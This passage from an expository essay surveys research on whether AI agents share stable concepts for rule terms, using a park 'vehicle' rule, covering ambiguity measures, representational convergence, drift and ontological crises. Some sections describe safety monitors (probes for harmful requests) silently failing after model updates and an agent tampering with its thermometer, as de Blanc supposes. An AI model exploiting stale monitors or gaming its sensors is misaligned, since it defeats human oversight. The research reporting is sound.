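Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't claim that every ambiguity is worth preserving, and a park needs some answer about e-scooters. They describe a moderation system that gives a model several paraphrases of one policy. If the model's verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, alerting them to a choice they need to make. The system wouldn't flag a contested case if the model gave the same answer for every paraphrase.

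### Measuring ambiguity by its consequences

A drafter could also test a rule before anyone uses it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA, which depends on what people think a rule implies for particular cases. Each person, or "rater", answers whether the rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the two answers give a single judgment:

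x = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2.

If m is the average of x over all raters, the rule's ambiguity in that case is 4m(1 − m). The DELTA score is the average ambiguity over all cases. It runs from 0, when everyone gives the same clear answer in every case, to 1.

If half the raters think the park rule permits e-scooters and half think it prohibits them, m is 0.5 and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if every rater answers that the rule neither permits nor prohibits them. Dong and colleagues can separate these two sources of ambiguity, which is useful because each requires different precautions. Wardens who all find the rule unclear will probably ask for guidance, but they may never ask if each of them finds it clear and they read it differently.

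Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 versions of a university speech policy and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, balanced by political party, rated each policy. Scores from language models playing different stakeholders correlated moderately with the human scores (rank correlation 0.48). The correlation was much weaker when a model directly rated how ambiguous each policy was. In an artificial set of policies, some sounded decisive but divided the simulated raters, and the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order. Dong and colleagues designed that set to expose this weakness in direct ratings, but it still shows that a precise-sounding rule can produce disagreement.

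Dong and colleagues also tested the idea that ambiguity helps people with different views cooperate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of the slogan "we are the 99%", which united people with very different grievances. In four online consultations, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, Dong and colleagues found no sign that ambiguous statements won more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment with AI-written compromise statements, the more ambiguous ones got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and did little to win over opponents. These findings are only correlations. Voting on a website is also very different from negotiating a treaty, where vague wording may be what allows both sides to sign.

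DELTA scores depend on the choice of cases and raters. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss cases that no policy author would have anticipated, the ones Waismann and Hart worried about. In the automated version, GPT-5 writes the cases and creates the stakeholders, and Gemini 2.5 Flash plays all of them. If Gemini applies the same definition of a vehicle in every role, 30 simulated stakeholders might agree about an e-scooter where 30 real people would not, and the rule would get a low ambiguity score.

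## Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

Long definitions and closed lists help agents agree by specifying how to classify particular cases. Rules could be much shorter if the agents already classified things the same way. An identifier such as ex:Vehicle would then only need to point to a category that every network had formed during training, without defining its boundaries.

### Why networks might converge

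For each input, a network produces a pattern of activity called a representation, which researchers record as a long list of numbers. The numbers in one network's list don't correspond to those in another's, and the lists may differ in length. Researchers therefore give both networks the same set of inputs and compare which inputs get similar lists within each network and which get very different ones.

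Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that the ways networks represent data grow more alike as the networks improve. They compared vision networks with language models given captions of the same images, and found that more capable language models matched the vision networks better. Their explanation is that images and text both come from one world, so networks that learn enough from either are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

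In a 2021 blog post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth observed that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A driver who sees a car coming needs to know its position, speed and rough size, but not how the atoms in its doors are arranged. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most things have short summaries like this, that human concepts are typically such summaries, and that very different minds will learn approximately the same ones. If he is right, it would be much simpler to align AI with what people want.

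One commenter on the post believed such abstractions are useful but doubted they are unique. If each phenomenon had only one natural theory, it would be hard to explain why competing schools of science exist. An identifier needs the abstractions to be unique, because two useful ways of dividing up the same objects can put an e-scooter in different categories. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the mathematics he uses to describe them.

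*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden quantities. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin thousands of times. The coin's bias is a hidden quantity that can be worked out from either half of the tosses alone. Once it is known, neither half helps predict the other. If one reasoner uses a hidden quantity with both properties, that reasoner can always calculate it from the quantities the other uses. The result holds approximately if the conditions do.

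"Vehicle" probably does not meet these conditions. A and B could make identical predictions about an e-scooter's speed, weight and noise but differ in whether they classify it as a vehicle, because no observation would settle the question. Even where a translation between two sets of concepts exists, someone has to find it and attach the right word to it.

### Two ways to measure similarity

The most common measure in this debate is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, researchers list the k inputs that network P places closest to it, N_P(i), and the k that network Q places closest, N_Q(i). With n inputs,

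overlap = (1/n) × the sum over all i of |N_P(i) ∩ N_Q(i)| / k.

An overlap of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement at once. Researchers first shift each network's representations so that their average is zero. They then calculate the similarity of every two inputs by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. If P_ij and Q_ij are the similarities of inputs i and j in the two networks,

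CKA = Σ P_ij Q_ij / √(Σ P_ij² × Σ Q_ij²),

where each sum runs over every i and j. CKA is 1 if all of Q's similarities are the same positive multiple of P's.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose P and Q each represent six objects by a single number instead of the usual thousands:

| Object | Position in P | Position in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Car | −10 | −10 |
| Bus | −10 | −10 |
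| Bicycle | 0 | 10 |
| E-scooter | 0 | 10 |
| Wheelchair | 10 | 0 |
| Pram | 10 | 0 |

In both networks, the car's nearest neighbour is the bus, the bicycle's is the e-scooter and the wheelchair's is the pram, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. With one number per object, x_i in one network and y_i in the other, CKA reduces to (Σ x_i y_i)² / (Σ x_i² × Σ y_i²), which is 200² / (400 × 400) = 0.25. P and Q group the objects into the same pairs but differ in how the three pairs are related.

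### What remained after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can score well on CKA even if they have nothing in common. This happens when representations are long and inputs are few, because chance similarities then don't average out. For two unrelated networks, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the representations and n is the number of inputs. The overlap expected by chance between their sets of k nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), whatever the size of the networks. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

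Depth also inflates the score. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs, so that a photograph of a bridge might be paired with a caption about a frog. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. After many shuffles, they found a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

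calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for the search over layers, they repeated the whole search after each shuffle and set the threshold from the best chance scores.

They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Before calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. As the language models became more capable, the inputs they placed near each other increasingly matched those in the vision networks, but the distances between neighbours and the shape of the whole arrangement did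 not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods.

### Coarse categories and fine distinctions

Even the agreement on neighbours was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an agreement of 0.135 between one vision network and one language model on a Wikipedia set of the same size, which means that only one or two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest for its caption.

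When Koepke and colleagues let the networks choose neighbours from 15 million images and captions, the overlap fell to 0.008. With few alternatives, both networks may match a photograph of a car to the only other car, but with millions, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Longer captions raised the overlap only up to a point. The researchers also tested 55 language models and found that, as recent models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, they no longer followed the original trend of matching vision networks better.

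Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the size of the set, since comparing the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than comparing the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues had themselves found that overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. Both results fit the view that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

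Networks that process the same type of input agree much better. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 even with millions of inputs. When six language models read detailed captions of pictures from a single category, they ranked how similar the captions were in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging for written rules, since the agents that apply them are mostly language models. However, if one agent in a park works from camera images and another from written descriptions, they would probably both separate scooters from horses but may differ on whether an e-scooter is more like a bicycle or a toy.

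Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why different networks can give an object the same neighbours but at different distances. They suppose that every object has a small set of attributes, which are largely the same across networks but weighted differently. An e-scooter, for example, has wheels and a motor and carries a person. Another object with all three attributes will be close to it in any good network, but how close depends on how much weight the network gives to motors.

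They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into representations for uses such as search, agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. This fits their view that networks learn rare things less accurately. If the same holds for objects, networks may agree least about rare objects such as delivery robots and tanks on plinths, which are also the cases a rule is most likely to leave unclear.

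### Connections, distances and repeated training

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper separated the two by using a global measure that ignores distances. It found each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also rose with the networks' capability.

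You et al. then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two networks. A loose requirement for matching lengths left 86% of the local agreement and 83% of the global agreement, while a strict one left about 6% of each. The drop under the strict requirement is unsurprising because a 1% difference in length removes nearly two-thirds of a link's weight at that setting. The trend towards greater similarity in more capable networks also flattened, which is more telling. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are connected, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

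Shi and colleagues doubt that the spanning trees add much. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. On real vision and language networks, these links made up about 88% of the links that both trees shared, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one.

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether calibration had shown that global similarity doesn't grow. The layer with the highest chance score largely determines the threshold, and in some families of networks that chance score grows with size at least as fast as the real score. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. But in one family, a different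 way of preparing the numbers did reverse it. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

Two runs of the same training procedure can also produce different arrangements. Shi and colleagues studied this in a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction step can undo any stretching of the representation, so the random numbers at the start of training determine how stretched it is, rather than the data. Under plain training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, a common technique that penalises large values inside the network, pairs agreed reliably when trained on about 4,000 examples or more.

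Results for larger image networks were less predictable. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours within the set tolerance even without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues hadn't expected. But when they trained the two networks in each pair with different objectives, all 64 pairs disagreed on neighbours, even with 500,000 images. Agreement between two versions from one developer is therefore weak evidence that another developer's network will agree with them.

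### Do two searches find the same features?

Someone would have to find the concept of a vehicle inside a network before ex:Vehicle could point to it. Researchers often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to adverbs like "often".

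Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if its features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which writes them back. A cosine similarity of 1 means two features point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

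The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. For example, one autoencoder had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the best match in the other responded to characters inside longer words.

The method therefore doesn't produce a unique list of a network's concepts. Both autoencoders examined the same network, so the result doesn't show that different networks have different concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as the set it "truly" uses.

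Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The figure may be higher partly because these autoencoders had fewer features. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders overlap more. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder, the part of an autoencoder that writes a feature back.

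Removing the features that recurred in nearly every run damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Although they differed individually between runs, together they occupied much the same region of the representation, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes.

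Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. With one type of autoencoder, training on 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) gave a reconstruction nearly as good as training on 500 million. But by a strict standard like Paulo and Belrose's, only 2% of the features matched those of the larger run, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. So two autoencoders can work about equally well without finding the same features.

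Evidence from different networks is also partly encouraging. Bangachev and colleagues found that networks often looked more alike when compared by their autoencoder features than by their raw representations. But this comparison again measures the overall arrangement of features, so it doesn't show that any particular feature in one network has a counterpart in another.

Many language models may well have a stable feature for vehicles, but its activation varies in strength. If a car activates the feature strongly and an e-scooter activates it weakly, someone still has to decide how strong the activation must be for an object to count as a vehicle.

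### The same order, a different line

Suppose two new networks, C and D, score each of the ten park objects on how clearly it is a vehicle, and their scores are identical. C bans anything that scores above 6.5, and D bans anything above 3.5.

| Object | Score in both networks | C's decision | D's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | vehicle | vehicle |
| Bus | 9 | vehicle | vehicle |
| Ambulance | 8 | vehicle | vehicle |
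| Bicycle | 7 | vehicle | vehicle |
| E-scooter | 6 | not a vehicle | vehicle |
| Delivery robot | 5 | not a vehicle | vehicle |
| Tank on a plinth | 4 | not a vehicle | vehicle |
| Wheelchair | 3 | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Pram | 2 | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Toy car | 1 | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |

Networks C and D put the objects in the same order and at the same distances from one another. Neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1, with or without calibration. Yet C and D disagree about the e-scooter, the delivery robot and the tank, the same three objects that A and B disagree about. With all ten objects weighted equally, the disagreement rate between C and D is also 30%.

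The similarity measures miss the disagreement because they compare only the scores, and each network applies its own cutoff in a later step. Comparing the final decisions as well would include that step, but that amounts to measuring the disagreement rate, which requires testing both networks on the doubtful cases.

Networks can also make the same decisions with different representations. If D squared all its scores (100, 81, 64 and so on) and moved its line from 3.5 to 12.25, it would ban the same objects as before, but the distances between its scores would change. Its CKA with C would fall below 1, even though the two would still disagree about the same objects. A CKA score alone therefore doesn't show whether two networks make the same decisions.

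A shared order would still be useful. Suppose the parks department rules that a delivery robot is a vehicle and a tank on a plinth isn't. If C and D keep their order and move their lines to fit, these two rulings settle all ten cases. A and B can't have the same order, because A bans the e-scooter but not the tank, and B does the reverse. To settle all ten cases, they would also need a ruling on the e-scooter.

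Real judge models seem to differ both in how strict they are and in how they rank answers. Claude was stricter than o3 when both applied OpenAI's Model Spec, but this explained only part of their disagreement, so they must also have ranked some answers differently.

### What is a shared pattern about?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between patterns doesn't determine what they represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person hasn't made a mistake about the horse. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means only "dog", which makes it an error when a horse causes it.

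Similarity scores can't provide that explanation. They avoid Putnam's swap of car and horse, because researchers compare how two networks respond to the same inputs. But if both networks respond to dogs and badly lit horses in the same way, they get a perfect score whether they share the concept "dog" and make the same mistake, or share a broader concept and make no mistake. Landau and Keren see the inflated scores that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical example of this problem. That seems to be a different problem, since calibration can correct for chance similarity but can't show whether the shared concept is "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light".

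*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become alike but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution, because a distribution isn't a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on knowledge of the distribution. They would then have to explain what makes a pattern of activity count as knowledge of one thing rather than another, which is Landau and Keren's question.

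Landau and Keren think the answer probably depends on what a pattern does. Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that this function comes from evolution. A language model has no evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning and feedback can also give a state its function. On this view, researchers need to look at how later parts of a system use a pattern. C and D represent the e-scooter in the same way, with a score of 6, but C allows it into the park and D does not. If use helps determine meaning, the score may mean different things in the two networks.

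## Does a concept inside a network stay the same as training continues?

Networks C and D scored the ten objects identically but set different boundaries. An update can create the same kind of difference between the old and new versions of a single network. If developers attach ex:Vehicle to a pattern of activity inside agent A, they need to know whether later training will move the pattern and whether A will still ban the same objects.

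### Three meanings of "drift"

Researchers use the word "drift" for several changes, only one of which alters a term's extension.

In statistics, concept drift means the right answer for the same input changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. A model trained on the old usage will misclassify new reviews that use the word, even though nothing inside the model has changed. If the parks department ruled tomorrow that e-scooters are vehicles, B would be wrong about them for the same reason.

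The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. Over days and weeks, the set of neurons in an animal's hippocampus that respond to a familiar place gradually changes, although the animal behaves as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in how a brain or network represents a task without any change in performance on that task. If performance changes too, the paper calls it learning or forgetting.

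Finally, a network may start to decide the same cases differently, which is a change of extension. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, measures this with what amounts to the disagreement rate, where A and B are two successive versions of one system.

The disagreement rate between model versions can be very high. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of Claude Opus review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the same instructions. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers, and Opus 5.5, from September, only 12%. Of the 22 papers that Guo compared directly, 15 (68%) went from accept to reject and none went the other way. Running either version a second time changed its verdict on only one paper.

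Opus 4.6 and 5.5 resemble C and D to some extent. Their rankings of another 57 papers correlated at 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. The two versions differed in their written criticism as well as their threshold for acceptance. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the written criticism alone. Replacing the earlier version's criticism with the later version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two versions as raters.

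*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied models that mark essays and found that all five version changes shifted how severely the models marked, though not always in the same direction. But a new version of a commercial model may differ from the old one in many ways besides extra training. To find out what happens to a concept, researchers have to look inside one network at many points during training.

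### Following a for loop through two trillion tokens

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, did this with OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained mostly to write code. He examined 35 copies that its developers had saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. He followed 169 "constructs", named pieces of Python such as the keyword "for" or the function "len". Python should be a favourable case for stability, because its designers have defined exactly what a for loop is.

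For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activity on prompts where the word functioned as code with its activity on prompts where the word appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. He defined the construct's carriers as the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) whose activity differed most between the two sets of prompts. To estimate the noise, he repeated the measurement on the same copy of the model with different surrounding code. The two sets of carriers overlapped by 84%, so noise alone can account for an apparent turnover of 16%.

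Wilam could check behaviour for 16 of the constructs, those whose grammar largely determines what comes next. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". He measured the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token) at these positions. The loss had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of the way through training. It then stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose slightly in the other four.

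Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, but for all 169 constructs the set was still changing at the last checkpoint. The change did slow down, and over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% of the set to 30%. Wilam also inserted artificial settling into the data to test whether his method would detect it. The method detected 99% of abrupt cases but missed gradual settling that began after about a trillion tokens, so some constructs may have been gradually settling.

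To test whether the carriers contribute to the model's predictions or just happened to be active, Wilam removed a construct's carriers from the network and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing the same number of random neurons. The figures are medians across constructs. The last column, calculated from the second, gives the equivalent fall in the probability of the correct token.

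| Neurons removed | Extra loss over a random set | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current carriers, at 4 billion tokens | 0.06 | 6% |
| Current carriers, at 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 22% |
| Current carriers, at 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 33% |
| Carriers from 84 billion tokens, removed at 2 trillion | 0.14 | 13% |

The model came to depend more on its current carriers long after its behaviour had stopped improving. Only 14% of the old carriers were still in the current set, and the old carriers had lost much of their importance. Removing the old carriers did more damage than removing random neurons for 10 of the 14 constructs Wilam could test, but chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eleven.

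Neurons that left a construct's set later returned in 57% of about 18 million departures, compared with 17% for similar neurons that had also been outside the set. The full set never came back together. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons able to carry it, but that the neurons carrying it at any one time keep changing. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity, could still recognise a typical construct with more than 99% accuracy at each of the three checkpoints where he ran it.

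The study covers one training run of one model, and the removal test covers only the constructs with a predictable next token. It is good evidence that the neurons behind a concept can change while the concept keeps working, but it doesn't test whether the concept's boundary moves. Wilam measured how well the model continued `for` loops, which Python defines exactly. A similar test for "vehicle" would first require deciding whether e-scooters count.

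### The same output from an elephant

Of the explanations Wilam considers, the best supported is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training wanders among them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how this is possible in a very simple network. It multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get an internal representation h, then multiplies h by a second table W₂ to get the output:

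h = W₁x and output = W₂h.

Suppose we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any table that has an inverse. The internal representation becomes Qh, but the output W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x still equals W₂W₁x, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that arranged a network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its performance on the task.

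Real networks have less freedom in how they represent a task. Braun and colleagues found that a network whose output survives small random changes to its weights has to use representations that reflect the task. Training may favour such networks, which would rule out arbitrary representations but still allow them to change somewhat.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

After the long first phase of training, developers adjust a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Most updates to a deployed agent would be one of these two types, and some of them change the model's concepts very little.

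In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) described a concept by the region that its examples occupy inside a network. The region has an axis, the average direction of the examples, and a span, the distance from the axis to the furthest example, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. When they trained an image-and-text model by reinforcement learning to answer questions about pictures, the axes rotated by roughly 13 degrees (a distance of about 0.026) in the final layer and hardly moved in earlier layers. They also trained a small language model on 500 school maths problems, and most of the 18 concepts they tracked barely changed. The clearest exception was "minute", whose span in a late layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594.

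These figures can't show whether the model changed what it would count as an example of "minute", because the researchers chose the examples by the words they contained and kept the same ones throughout. They measured only where the model placed those examples. The span also depends entirely on the furthest example, so one odd sentence can change it.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes in individual features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from all the saved versions of the network and kept it fixed, because separately trained autoencoders find different features even in the same network. Over 13 checkpoints of training on maths, only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around equations.

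The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when the grader required the answer in a particular wrapper, but much less when the grader ignored the wrapper. Adding the strengthened features to the original model had nearly the same effect. So the model had mainly learned to put its answers in the required wrapper. Du and colleagues measured how strongly each feature fired and how many problems the model solved, and we can't tell from either figure which cases a model counts under a term.

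How stable a network looks also depends on the measure, so a developer could honestly report very different figures for the same network. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activity before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96. When the researchers translated the same activity into an autoencoder's features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

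Fine-tuning a model on new facts can change its answers about old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small language model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then dropped to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

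To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which was made from pieces of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena" and placed in Greece. Others had random codes as names. After the model learned 10,000 places with realistic names, it made mistakes about real places such as Milan, and its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points. After it learned 10,000 places with codes, accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

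Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how the model represented the real places. With either type of name, the representations moved by about 0.05 while the model learned the question format. With realistic names, they kept moving, reaching about 0.11. The representations also shifted relative to one another instead of all moving together. The similarity between two real places changed by 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.02 under a method that prevented most of the forgetting.

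Of the studies of later training covered here, this one comes closest to showing a change of extension, because the same question about the same city got a different answer. By van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, the change is forgetting rather than representational drift. The result is about facts, not about applying a rule to doubtful cases, but it suggests that an update on an apparently separate subject could affect a rule. For example, a developer who taught A the names of thousands of new scooter models might find that A had become less reliable about the old ones.

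### The price of holding a concept still

Developers could try to prevent these changes by freezing the relevant part of the network. Si and Qin (2026) tested the drawbacks of freezing in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They trained image networks on a series of classification tasks and tracked how each network represented the images from the first task.

Si and Qin tested a method that penalised changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It kept the representations almost still, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, preserved accuracy on old tasks better than any other method they tried, even though the representations kept drifting. They then added a penalty to replay that anchored the first task's representation directly. The stronger they made the penalty, the less the representation drifted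 and the worse the network did on new tasks, while its accuracy on the first task was the same with or without the anchor.

These were small networks, and the penalty may have interfered with learning for reasons unrelated to drift. Si and Qin don't rule out a way of anchoring that interferes less. Van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of learning, not something that helps it. Whether or not drift helps learning, it will be hard to keep a network's internal representations fixed while it learns new things.

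Kaplan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. When they let training change only the attention layers, which move information between words, the model kept 93% of its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Self-distillation worked better. It penalises the model when the probabilities it gives to possible answers differ from those of an earlier copy of itself. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. In their experiment with invented places, a comparable penalty on changes to the weights hardly helped.

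This suggests that, to keep a rule's meaning stable, it may be better to hold a model's answers steady and let its neurons change. But the method preserves the old copy's wrong answers along with its right ones, and it only protects the kinds of answers that come up in training. If no e-scooters appear there, nothing directly holds the model to its earlier decision about them.

### When the label goes stale

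Some developers already tie labels to internal patterns by training a linear probe to recognise, for example, harmful requests from a model's activity. They leave the probe running as a monitor, then update the model without updating the probe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four things, including harmful requests and private information, on two language models. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the method. Only 1% to 3% lost that much after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information degraded the most, and those for requests the model should refuse the least.

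Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. The updated models therefore still separated private from non-private text, but along a different direction from the one the old probe read. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels, by realigning the updated model's activity with the original's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried to avoid the problem by describing each input in terms of its similarity to a fixed set of example inputs. Since an update moves the examples too, an input's position relative to them changes less. In one small model, this kept the average loss below five points in every setting.

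A label can fail even when nothing is wrong with network C. Suppose the developers attach a monitor that reports "ex:Vehicle" for any score above 6.5, the threshold above which C bans an object. An update then doubles all of C's scores and raises its threshold to 13. C bans the same four objects as before, but the monitor now also reports the e-scooter (12), the delivery robot (10) and the tank (8) as vehicles, although C still lets all three in.

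Realigning the scores would repair that monitor, but it wouldn't help if an update left the scores alone and lowered C's line to 3.5 to match D's. The monitor's output wouldn't change, even though C would now make the same decisions as D. A developer who checked only the feature would conclude that the meaning of "vehicle" hadn't changed.

Even when researchers can see that a network has changed inside, they have trouble telling which decisions are affected. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether internal changes predict which answers will get worse after an update. On coding tasks, they mostly did little better than guessing. So the decisions themselves need to be retested after an update.

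### When the categories themselves go

So far the network has kept some version of the concept. The problem is larger if a system replaces its whole picture of the world with one that has no place for the old term. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He used "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, not a published file.

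He imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain, so it can't tell which outcomes are better. Physicists have worked out how to define temperature in quantum theory, but the agent would have to do similar work for everything it cared about.

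One way to avoid the crisis is to define goals in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because those don't change when the theory does. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People want the room to be warm, and an agent whose only goal is a certain thermometer reading may tamper with the thermometer.

His own proposal was to build a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each state s in the new model, φ gives a probability for every old state o that s might correspond to. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values:

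new value of s = the sum over all o of φ(o given s) × old value of o.

His program looks for a map that makes the two models' predictions agree. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

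De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map his program found, with rounded probabilities. The last column adds a goal he didn't consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

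| New square | Matching old square | Value for "right end" | Value for "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
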